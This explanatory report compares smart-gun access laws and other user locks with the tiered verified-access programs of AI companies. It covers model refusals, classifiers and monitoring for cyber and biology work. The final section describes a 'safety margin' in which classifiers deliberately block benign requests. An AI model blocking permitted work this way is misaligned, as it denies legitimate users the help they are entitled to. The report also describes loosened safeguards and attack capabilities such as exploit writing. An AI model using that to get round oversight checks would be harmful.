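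The four years between the repeal and Biofire's launch are weak evidence either way, since developing such a gun can take five to ten years. Stronger evidence is that no large gun maker had announced plans to sell one by July 2026, seven years after the repeal. If the ban had been the main obstacle, at least one of them should have shown some interest by now. A defender of the mandate theory could reply that the stocking rule is still law and that other states might pass something stricter.

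The usual comparison of states with and without the law cannot settle such a question, because the trigger clause affected the market in every state.

The law probably made a product that was already hard to sell dangerous to sell, at least in 2014. It was probably not the main reason user-authorized guns failed, because companies had failed without it and large ones have stayed away since the ban ended. Sales figures from Biofire and its two competitors would help settle the question, since strong sales would suggest the demand had existed all along.

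### Five questions for an access mandate

New Jersey's experience suggests five questions to ask about any law that restricts a product to approved users, including a law that makes AI companies check their customers.

1. What event triggers it? If the requirement begins when one company volunteers, opponents can concentrate on that company, and its competitors gain by doing nothing. A fixed date avoids this, but it may arrive before the technology is ready. California's approach of a date plus an official finding is a compromise, though it gives a lot of power to whoever makes the finding.

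2. Does the required technology work yet? New Jersey's legislators wrote a reliability standard into the law but left it to the attorney general to apply after a gun was already on sale. A clearer rule would state how many false rejections and false acceptances are tolerable and who will measure them.

3. Who bears the cost of going first? In 2014 it fell on Armatix and two shop owners, while the large gun makers paid nothing. A rule that binds all competitors on the same day spreads the cost. A grant or a guaranteed purchase moves it to taxpayers.

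4. What happens to existing alternatives? If they disappear from the shops, someone whom the new product wrongly refuses may have nowhere else to go. If they remain, people who want to avoid the check can simply choose them. New Jersey's ban would have done some of both, because it would have kept ordinary handguns out of the shops but left those already in people's homes untouched.

5. Who is exempt, and would the reason for the exemption apply to anyone else? Police can argue that they are unusually likely to need a gun that fires at once. So can a woman whose violent former partner has threatened to kill her, but under the 2002 law she could have bought only a personalized handgun from a New Jersey dealer.

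## User authorization that did spread

Locks that recognize their users are common on other products. Nearly every new car needs a coded key, many people unlock their phones with a finger or a face, and shops check the chip in a customer's bank card. Like the guns, these locks contain electronics, sometimes reject the right person and cost money, so they help test the explanations for why the guns did not spread. A fourth device, which stopped American cars from starting until front-seat occupants had buckled their seat belts, was backed by law and still failed.

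### Engine immobilizers

Thieves used to start cars by hot-wiring them. An immobilizer prevents this by disabling circuits the engine needs, such as the ignition or the fuel pump, unless a transponder in the key sends the right radio code to a receiver near the ignition lock. Like the rings and watches that unlock some guns, it detects an object rather than identifying a person.

The European Union (1995) required immobilizers on new types of car from January 1997 and on all new cars from October 1998. Manufacturers had been selling some cars with them, mostly expensive ones, since about 1990, and many began changing production before the deadline. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

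*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this sudden change to measure the device's effect on theft. Cars with immobilizers were newer, and the risk of theft depends on a car's age, so simply comparing cars with and without the device would have been misleading. The study instead tracked thefts from 1995 to 2008 for 24 models that manufacturers had sold both with and without an immobilizer. The device became standard in different models in different years, which helped separate its effect from the general trend in theft. The study left out models that had a major redesign at the same time, since thieves might have been reacting to the redesign.

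*The engine immobiliser*, published in 2016, estimates that the device reduced car theft by 40 percent after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars. Without that adjustment, the estimate is about 60 percent. The 2013 version of the paper estimated, imprecisely, that theft of cars without the device rose by about a quarter.

The device was also cheap, at €50 per car. In 1995 thieves stole about 1 in 200 Dutch cars. At that rate, a car that stayed on the road for 14.5 years had roughly a 7 percent chance of being stolen. A 40 percent reduction lowers that chance by about 3 percentage points, so manufacturers had to fit about 34 cars to prevent one theft. That cost €1,700, while estimates of what a theft costs society start at about €5,000.

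Few drivers would have bought an immobiliser themselves. In a 2005 survey, almost 90 percent of Dutch car owners said they had not added any security device to their car. Western Australia first offered a voluntary subsidy, starting in 1997. Potter and Thomas report in *Engine Immobilisers* that many owners took it up, but interest was declining by 1999 and the government made the scheme compulsory.

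The United States encouraged immobilizers instead of requiring them. Under a 1984 law, manufacturers had to mark the parts of frequently stolen models unless they fitted an antitheft device that was likely to work as well. General Motors (GM), which made eight of the ten models with the highest theft rates in 1985, began fitting immobilizers in 1986. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) compares the GM models that received them with similar American models that did not. Between 1983–88 and 1992–95, thefts of the GM models fell from 9.5 to 2.1 per 1,000 new cars, while the rate for the others fell only from 4.5 to 4.3.

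Farrell credits immobilizers with the whole 80 percent fall in American vehicle theft since 1990, but this comparison can't show that they caused all of it. He also thinks the Dutch estimate is too low, because manufacturers had already fitted immobilizers to some of the riskiest cars before the Dutch data begin, and because thieves would have found fewer unprotected cars to switch to over time.

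GM was the first to adopt immobilizers, which helped its customers, partly by shifting thefts to other cars. Thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose as GM and Ford protected their riskiest models. Hyundai and Kia were slow to adopt immobilizers, and their cars later became easy targets for thieves. IIHS, a safety institute that insurers fund, reports in *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* that immobilizers were already standard on 62 percent of other manufacturers' models in 2000. Its *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* puts the 2011 figure at 92 percent for other brands but only 17 percent for Hyundai and Kia.

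Thieves noticed that many Hyundai and Kia cars lacked immobilizers, and videos of the thefts spread online. In December 2025 the two companies reached a settlement with 36 state attorneys general and agreed to put immobilizers in all their future vehicles, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Announces Multistate Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). Gun makers faced the opposite pressure, because customers punished those that showed interest in a lock.

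### Phones

Apple added a fingerprint sensor to the iPhone in 2013. The sensor has trouble with wet and dirty fingers, the same problem that made Smith & Wesson give up on fingerprints for guns, but a phone's owner can type a passcode instead. Reisinger (2016) reported in *Fortune* that the iPhone also requires the passcode after a restart, after 48 hours without use and after five failed fingerprint attempts. The limit on attempts also reduces false acceptances, since a thief can try only a few fingers.

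Apple told reporters that the average iPhone user unlocked the phone 80 times a day (MacRumors, 2016). If the fingerprint reader refused its owner 1 time in 50, she would have to type her passcode once or twice a day. That is a minor nuisance in a phone, but the same error rate in a gun would mean 20 extra failures in every 1,000 attempts to fire it. A phone that wrongly refuses its owner does little harm even in an emergency, because anyone can call the emergency services from a locked phone.

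When Apple introduced the fingerprint reader, it said that about half of smartphone owners did not use a passcode. By 2016, 89 percent of iPhone users who had the reader were using it. The reader works only on a phone that has a passcode, so at least 89 percent of those users had one. Both figures come from Apple and describe different groups, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

The fingerprint reader made it much less work to keep a phone locked. If a fingerprint is three seconds faster than a PIN, it saves four minutes over 80 unlocks. No law required the reader, and buyers who disliked it could leave it off, so Apple risked little by going first.

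### Chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a bank card holds the same data for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip creates a new code for each purchase, so a copied code is useless the next time. The chip shows only that the card is genuine, so many countries combined it with a PIN, which shows that the person holding the card is entitled to use it. American credit cards relied on a signature instead, and the card networks stopped requiring one in 2018.

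American banks and shops had little reason to switch from magnetic stripes to chips. Chip cards and chip terminals were of little use without each other. The banks that issued the cards bore most of the losses from counterfeits used in shops, so shops had less reason to buy chip terminals. Although the chip standard dated from the 1990s, American banks issued almost nothing but stripe cards until shortly before 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2015).

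Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks ended this standoff by changing who paid for fraud. According to the Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015), from October 1, 2015, the loss would fall on whichever party still relied on the magnetic stripe. More precisely, Kansas City Fed economist Fumiko Hayashi explains that the shop pays if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has no terminal that can read it. Otherwise, the bank still pays.

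Suppose criminals spend $1,000 a year in a shop with counterfeit copies of chip cards, and a chip terminal costs $300. The bank bore that loss under the old rule, so the shop had no reason to buy the terminal. Under the new rule, the shop loses $1,000 a year until it buys one. A shop that switched before its competitors stopped losing this money sooner, and most of its customers only had to insert a card instead of swiping it.

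In 2015, fewer than 1 in 20 in-person purchases with credit cards and ordinary debit cards used a chip card at a chip terminal. By 2022 almost 9 in 10 did, according to the Kansas City Fed. The effect on fraud is less clear. Mastercard reported that counterfeit fraud costs had fallen by 54 percent in a year at retailers that had switched to chips or nearly done so (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015*, 2016), but criminals could still use counterfeit cards at other shops. Hayashi found that, across all in-person purchases with ordinary debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, counterfeit fraud cost $9.00 per $10,000 spent in 2015 and $9.10 in 2021. On the networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it fell from $3.20 to $1.70.

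Cards still have a stripe so that a customer with a broken chip can pay, and this is probably part of the problem. A criminal can exploit this fallback by making a counterfeit card with a deliberately damaged chip, because the terminal may then read the stripe.

In many other countries, chip cards made fraud in shops harder and criminals moved online. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no similar surge in online fraud in America right after the switch, perhaps partly because fraud in shops was still easy. But the new rule did shift losses to merchants, who bore a significantly higher share of them afterwards (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018).

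### The seat-belt interlock

In August 1973 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began requiring new cars without automatic crash protection to have an interlock, which let the car start only if the driver and any front passenger had buckled their belts or at least pulled them out. The interlock checked what people did rather than who they were, but like a gun's lock it could stop a machine from working for its owner.

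The seat belt interlock worked well at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a study at 138 sites in which 59 percent of drivers of 1974 cars, which had the interlock, wore a belt, compared with 28 percent of drivers of 1973 cars, which had only a warning light and buzzer.

But many owners hated it. Car makers had only about six months' warning, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, and the system made mistakes. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as a person and keep the car from starting. The bypass button meant for such cases sometimes failed too. In some cars, the owner could simply unplug the interlock.

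NHTSA had done little testing beforehand. The one study the board found, which used rental cars, should have been a warning. Drivers wore belts on 56 percent of trips with the interlock and on about 50 percent with only a light and buzzer, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

Congress ended the seat-belt interlock requirement in October 1974, as Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars* recounts, about 14 months after it took effect. It also barred NHTSA from requiring any interlock, or any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Automotive Fleet reported a later survey that found overall belt use of about 20 percent, down from 25 percent three years earlier.

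Seat belt use in the United States rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 62 percent in 1992, according to the Transportation Research Board, as most states passed laws that let police fine drivers who didn't buckle up. Drivers could break these laws and still use their cars, whereas a working interlock would have kept the car from starting.

### How the cases compare

| | Engine immobilizer | Phone unlocking | Chip card | Seat-belt interlock | User-authorized gun |
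|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a false rejection | Owner is stranded | A few seconds lost | A delayed purchase | Owner is stranded | Owner may be unable to defend herself |
| Second way in | Spare key | Passcode | Stripe, another card or cash | Bypass button, which sometimes failed | Key or PIN on some models, too slow in a fight |
| Effort per use | None beyond using the key | Less than typing a PIN | About the same as swiping | Handle the belt before every start | Wear a ring or watch, or grip the sensor properly |
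| Who gains | Mostly the owner and the insurer | The owner | Whoever would bear the fraud | The people in the car | Often other people, such as children and victims of theft |
| Did every seller move at once? | Yes in Europe, no in the US | No | Nearly: one deadline for most US shops and banks | Yes | No |
| Unlocked units left | About 1 Dutch car in 10 by 2010 | Older phones, which wear out in a few years | Few cards lack a chip, but the stripe remains | Older cars, and new ones whose owners unplugged it | Hundreds of millions of ordinary guns in the US |

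Four cases chosen for their contrast can suggest, but not prove, the conditions under which a lock spreads. The products differ in many ways, and other examples might suggest different conditions.

Even so, these cases show that people will accept batteries and electronics in a lock. The Massachusetts police chiefs who distrusted electronics in a gun still recommended biometric safes. But an ordinary pistol has no battery to fail, while a car or phone with a dead battery is useless with or without a lock. Reliability is still a good, if narrower, explanation for why the guns did not spread, because a lock's mistakes matter most when the owner needs the product within seconds and has no other way to unlock it.

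Mandates don't always backfire either. Europe set a fixed date for a device that was already on sale and that drivers hardly noticed. The interlock also had a fixed date, but drivers had to do something before every trip, and it had barely been tried on the public. New Jersey's 2002 law had no fixed date, so opponents could hope to block it by preventing the first sale.

A mandate can also succeed when few buyers would have chosen the product. *Technologies of Violence* gives the example of rearview cameras. Drivers who had never used one greatly undervalued them, and NHTSA made them compulsory. Similar inexperience may explain some of the lack of interest in user-authorized guns, though trying one at a shooting range would not tell an owner whether it will work when someone attacks her.

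The disadvantage of going first remains a plausible explanation, but it depends on who suffers when a company holds back. Thieves turned to the cars of manufacturers that lagged, and the card networks made slow shops pay for fraud. A gun maker that leaves out a lock faces little comparable pressure in the United States, where the 2005 immunity law blocks most lawsuits over stolen guns. Requiring every gun maker to add locks at once would remove the disadvantage of going first, but customers can still reject a device that every seller has adopted, as they did with the interlock.

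The benefit of user authorization also depends on how long the old products last. Even in the Netherlands, thieves who switched to older cars without immobilizers at first cancelled out about a third of the immobilizer's benefit. Nearly all of those cars are off the road within about 25 years, but a gun can last much longer, so thieves would still have ordinary guns to steal for decades after shops stopped selling them.

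The gun compares badly on almost every row of the table, so these cases can't show which of its disadvantages mattered most.

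## How AI companies verify users and sort them into tiers

Unlike a gun's lock, an AI company can take days to check a user and can ask for documents, references and promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have built verification programs like this for cybersecurity and started similar ones for biology.

### One applicant's path

Suppose a woman runs a penetration testing company with eight employees. They break into clients' computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Claude often blocks this work, so she applies for Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

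She has to apply as an administrator of her company's account, because Anthropic accepts one application per organization. The account must be on the developer platform or the enterprise plan. Customers on cheaper plans can get only the lowest tier.

Anthropic then has an outside company, Persona, check her passport, and she may have to take a live selfie. She needs the physical document, since Anthropic rejects photocopies, scans and digital driver's licenses. Persona stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal. She also gives her company's legal name, address and registration number.

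Next she has to show that the company does what she says it does. An established testing firm needs only one credential, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams, or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Her company has none of these, so she has to supply all of the following:

- a business registration that is at least a year old;
- public information about the company's testing services;
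- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

She must also attest that the company has safeguards such as phishing-resistant logins, background checks on staff, and limits on what its computers can connect to. A thief who took over her account would get all the access Anthropic had approved her for.

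Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed reviews. An applicant who qualifies for the lowest tier gets that access while she waits.

Once approved, she still has to switch the tier on for a workspace, a separate area within the company's account, and add the testers who will use it. She may add only members of the team she named in the application, but they don't have to apply individually. Anthropic has therefore checked her and her company, and it relies on her to vouch for the testers.

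Even then, she may use the tier only on her own company's systems. Her business is testing clients' systems, so she needs a second approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service. Her staff can then use Claude on a client's behalf, but the client may receive only finished work that her staff have reviewed. Anthropic decides on these requests in about a week. If she served clients without approval, Anthropic could remove her from the program.

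Once the testers start work, Anthropic records their requests and Claude's answers to look for misuse. It keeps these records for 30 days by default for its Mythos models, which are the most restricted. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, people can review the flags, and a tester who breaks the rules can lose access to the tier.

### Who someone is and what she intends

The passport, the selfie and the registration number establish who the applicant is, but not what she wants to do with the model. The test report and the certificates are better evidence of her intent, because they show that her company has done this kind of work for paying clients, but a person with a legitimate career can still misuse a tool.

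Her description of the work is the only direct statement of her intentions, and anyone can write a plausible one. It still has some value because, if she lies, she breaks an agreement she accepted under a name Anthropic has checked, so the company can hold her responsible.

Records of what a security tester does after approval are better evidence of her intent than anything in her application, but they may not show whether she had permission. Testing a bank's website looks the same whether or not the bank has hired her. Anthropic therefore requires companies that test their own systems to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and OpenAI's rules limit users to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

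OpenAI verifies organizations using a government ID, which can show who is behind an account but not what the account is for. Its cyber program also asks about professional use, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

A gun's lock checks only the user's identity, but an AI company can at least ask users about their purpose and then monitor whether their use matches their answer.

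### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's cyber program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products. Since August 2026, the program has had two tiers above the standard service, called Blue and Red.

The Blue and Red tiers differ in how they handle two safeguards. A safety classifier outside the model may block a request, or the model itself may refuse one that OpenAI trained it to decline. When OpenAI launched the tiers, Blue removed the classifiers' blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but left the model's own refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

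OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome.

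The test contained only the kind of request that OpenAI reserves for Red, so these figures don't show how useful Blue is for its intended work of reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and checking that a repair works. On another of OpenAI's tests, which involved finding flaws and writing reports about them, the restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter reports.

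Blue loosens the safeguards on only some models. By late 2026 it reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, according to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.1 models kept their standard safeguards unless the user's organization also had Red, and GPT-6.2 kept them unless the user had Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. A researcher who works alone with Blue can therefore choose a stronger model that refuses more or an older one that refuses less.

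To get Daybreak approval, individuals must be at least 18, pay for a plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small device that proves to a website that the right person is signing in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. A user who turns off the required account protection can lose approval and then has to repeat the identity check and apply again.

The identity check happens once and ties the account to a person. After that, she proves who she is with the key, much as the owners of some user-authorized guns do with a magnetic or radio ring. She can lose the key, just as they can lose the ring. OpenAI tells users to register a second sign-in method. A user who loses every sign-in method but has saved a recovery key must wait 48 hours to get back in.

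Only organizations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. All Red organizations can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. To use the newer GPT-6 Cyber, an organization needs separate approval and must connect from an approved internet address. Paying OpenAI more doesn't guarantee access to either tier.

Both tiers are off by default, even for users OpenAI has vetted. An administrator has to enable them, and in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user also has to switch them on before sending a request. Vetting helps keep out people who would misuse the model, but OpenAI also worries that a model with looser safeguards could itself do damage while working for an honest user, a risk there is no need to take on ordinary requests.

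### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's program used to cover only Opus and Sonnet, its less restricted models. Since October 2026 it has also included Mythos, in all three tiers.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds attacks that the owner of a system has authorized, including writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, the software that flies aircraft and the networks that move money between banks. Every tier prohibits activity such as extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

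The tiers depend on how dangerous the work is, not how important the customer is. A power company doesn't qualify for Specialized Access just because it runs a grid. Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most such companies because they mainly need to protect their systems. To get Specialized Access, an organization has to show that it is authorized to test these critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target date for a decision.

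An organization can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25. One reason for such limits is that each additional user might misuse the tier or lose control of an account. If each user independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, an organization with 25 users would have about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one incident in a year. The chance would be about 7 percent with 75 users and 63 percent with 1,000.

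| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | What the applicant has to show | Models that refuse less | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Individuals and organizations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a hardware key | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models | Off until an administrator or user enables it |
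| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorized attacks and advanced research on flaws | Organizations | Identity, security skills and intended use | Also GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and the Cyber models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, from versions 5.1, 5.5 and 5.5 | No default limit on users |
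| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | Also credentials, certified testers or test reports | Same | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Attack tests on critical systems | Organizations | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access doesn't meet | Same | Up to 25 users; US government takes part in the review |

Anthropic requires everyone in its program to let it keep data, except that organizations with an existing exemption can continue to use it for internal work. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated monitoring would still run, but by default the customer's own staff would review what it flags. OpenAI handles data retention separately from access approval, so a customer approved for Daybreak doesn't automatically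 get an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data.

The same rules apply when customers use Claude through other companies' platforms. Google Cloud customers have to accept a safety addendum and share data with Anthropic before they can use the program. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's abuse monitoring has a 60-day tier for Claude models covered by the addendum, compared with 90 days for its standard tier. On Amazon Bedrock, another hosting service, people can't yet review automated flags, so Anthropic limits the program there to organizations with a data exemption.

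### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anybody can use Fable, while Mythos is for customers that Anthropic has vetted.

Classifiers check each request to Fable for a few risky subjects, including parts of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities by training another model on its answers. If a classifier flags the request, a weaker Opus model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Dianne Penn of Anthropic gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding flaws in a piece of software, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, that request would have gone to Opus 4.8. With Mythos, Anthropic loosens the safeguards in the fields it has vetted the customer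 for.

Anthropic created the split because the model had become very good at breaking into computers. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But most people don't want the model for this. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions.

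Because it uses one underlying model, Anthropic can move the boundary without training a new model for the public. Fable 5 would not look for flaws for the student, but from September 2026 Fable 5.1 would. It still handed off requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests.

The safeguards also affect ordinary work slightly. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks. On a similar test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. In each release, Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the gaps come from tasks in which the safeguards intervened.

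### From invitations to applications

Anthropic first released a model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to about 50 organizations it had invited. These partners used the model to search their own software for flaws, under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare.

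Project Glasswing's partners were organizations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By June, the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need such capabilities, and it could not invite them all individually. At the time, Penn told Axios there was no clear timeline for a more standard program.

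Anthropic then gave more people the results of its Mythos model without direct access to the model itself. A user who can type anything into Mythos may try to steer it toward an attack, but a user of a security product that returns only suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do so. In August, Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its tool for scanning a company's own code, and announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that partners would build the model into their products.

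OpenAI had made a similar arrangement 11 days earlier. Under its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security firms such as CrowdStrike and consultancies such as Accenture can use Daybreak to protect their clients, but the clients don't get the models. A small business can therefore benefit without proving anything to OpenAI.

In October, six months after inviting 50 organizations, Anthropic opened Mythos to applications through the three tiers. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid plan could then apply. US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5 during those six months.

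### Life sciences

The same model that helps design a gene therapy might help someone design a dangerous virus, so Fable sends professional life sciences questions to Opus models. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a program, developed with the US government, that lets life scientists use Mythos for research. The program now accepts applications under the name Life Sciences Verification Program.

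Each of Anthropic's programs loosens only the safeguards for its own field. A virologist whom Anthropic has approved for biology still faces the same safeguards as an ordinary customer when she asks for a software exploit.

OpenAI's program for biology accepts only organizations, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, position and authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. Comparing the research with the mission gives OpenAI a partial check on purpose that doesn't depend only on the applicant's word. For example, questions about viruses would be expected from a vaccine institute but would need explaining if they came from a marketing agency.

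The contract also requires the institution to name someone who monitors insider threats, and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI can end access without a refund. Institutions must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for biology.

OpenAI also gives special access to selected institutions, which it judges partly on their biosafety and security controls. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it calls its approach conservative and admits that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for researchers doing useful work.

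### The case for favoring defenders

Supporters of these programs call the idea differential access. A developer decides who gets a powerful capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

The argument for tiered access is that refusing everyone can leave computer systems more exposed than giving the capability to carefully chosen defenders would. Attackers may still get something similar by waiting for an open-weight model to catch up or by stealing a restricted one, and an intelligence service may build its own, while defenders who follow the rules get nothing in the meantime. Releasing the capability to everyone would give it to criminals on the same day as defenders.

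Supporters of tiered access propose matching access to risk. A company can release modest capabilities openly, and even pay defenders to adopt them, and offer more dangerous ones to customers it has checked. The most dangerous would go to very few organizations, or a single trusted operator could keep the model and use it to test other people's systems. Project Glasswing was close to the strictest tier, while Blue and Defense Access are in the middle.

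The company should then choose which defenders get access by considering how safely each organization can handle the capability and how much depends on that organization. These two criteria may favor different organizations. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have one computer technician, so it would probably do better with a finished security product than with direct access. A software company whose repairs protect thousands of customers is a stronger candidate for direct access.

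Much of the value of differential access depends on how many flaws defenders repair during their head start, and a company that can't repair any gains nothing from being early. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought that checking and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. Suppose a software company finds 100 serious flaws a month and can repair 60. After six months, it has repaired 360 and has 240 left. If attackers then get an equally good model, they may find many of the 240, but the company is still much better off than if everybody had started on the same day.

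Another difficulty is that someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and so far AI companies have mostly done so. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so researchers elsewhere can't qualify, however good their records.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would have regulators or independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign the tiers. They argue that companies can assign tiers quickly but without independent verification, and that fixed legal thresholds carry more authority but are slow and coarse. Anthropic's top tier is a small step toward outside control because the US government takes part in the reviews, but Anthropic created the tier itself.

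The proposal has three levels. Anyone could use AI for Learning, perhaps anonymously. AI for Exploration, meant for research and business, would require more identification as the systems became more capable. Full-Scale Frontier AI would be available only to vetted organizations, with full records of use.

A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest score would decide the level:

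T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A program that tutors schoolchildren would score 1 for its modest abilities and 1 for its educational purpose. If it could also work for hours without supervision and change things in the school's computer systems, its autonomy could score 3, and the whole program would move to the strictest level despite its harmless purpose.

This simple rule stops a company from getting a lenient level by describing its product as educational. But it gives each system a single level, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer the same model on different terms to different people. Taken literally, the proposal would put Fable 5.2 on the strictest level because of its general ability, and the public would lose a model that Anthropic thinks it has made safe enough by blocking a few subjects. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands and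 that some developers would publish their models anyway.

### How this differs from a gun lock

A thief who steals a gun also has its authenticator, and he can take as long as he likes to defeat it. An AI company's checks run on its own servers, so an attacker can send requests and study the answers, but he can't open the system and remove a part.

An AI company can also change its checks after release. In Anthropic's coding tool, cyber classifiers intervened about 60 percent less often per session with Fable 5.1 than they had with Fable 5 less than three months earlier. A gun maker that set its fingerprint reader too strictly would probably have to recall the guns or wait for customers to buy the next model.

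The same control lets a company take back access it should not have granted, which a gun maker cannot do with a stolen pistol. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again. When an organization changes Daybreak settings for a project on the developer platform, the change takes up to about 15 minutes.

AI companies depend on a power that Biofire promises its customers it does not have, and that many gun owners would not want it to have. Users of AI models have had less reason to object, perhaps because they never owned the model.

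Using a hosted model also leaves a record, unlike using an ordinary gun lock. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use and found that 15 already had a commercial basis at major providers, including account identification, request tracing, access control and a way to suspend a service. Records can reveal a pattern across many requests. A reviewer learns little from one question about a hospital's login page, but would worry much more about fifty requests that map the hospital's whole network with no sign that the hospital hired anyone to do it. Anthropic cites such drawn-out attacks as one reason for keeping data from its Mythos-class models, a practice that raises privacy objections.

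Finally, a gun either fires or doesn't, while a refused AI user can usually still use a weaker service. That helps only when the weaker service can do the job. For example, Fable may pass a penetration tester's request to Opus, which may also block it because it has its own cyber safeguards.

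## What the checks cost legitimate AI users

AI companies regularly turn away honest customers because a classifier flags a harmless request as dangerous or an identity check rejects a legitimate user. The companies accept some of these errors in advance. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected the classifiers to block a lot of harmless work and thought this was better than delaying the release.

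### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
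| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, responding to break-ins | Allow |

The margin covers much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group. Anthropic says any blocks on benign work are likely to be false positives.

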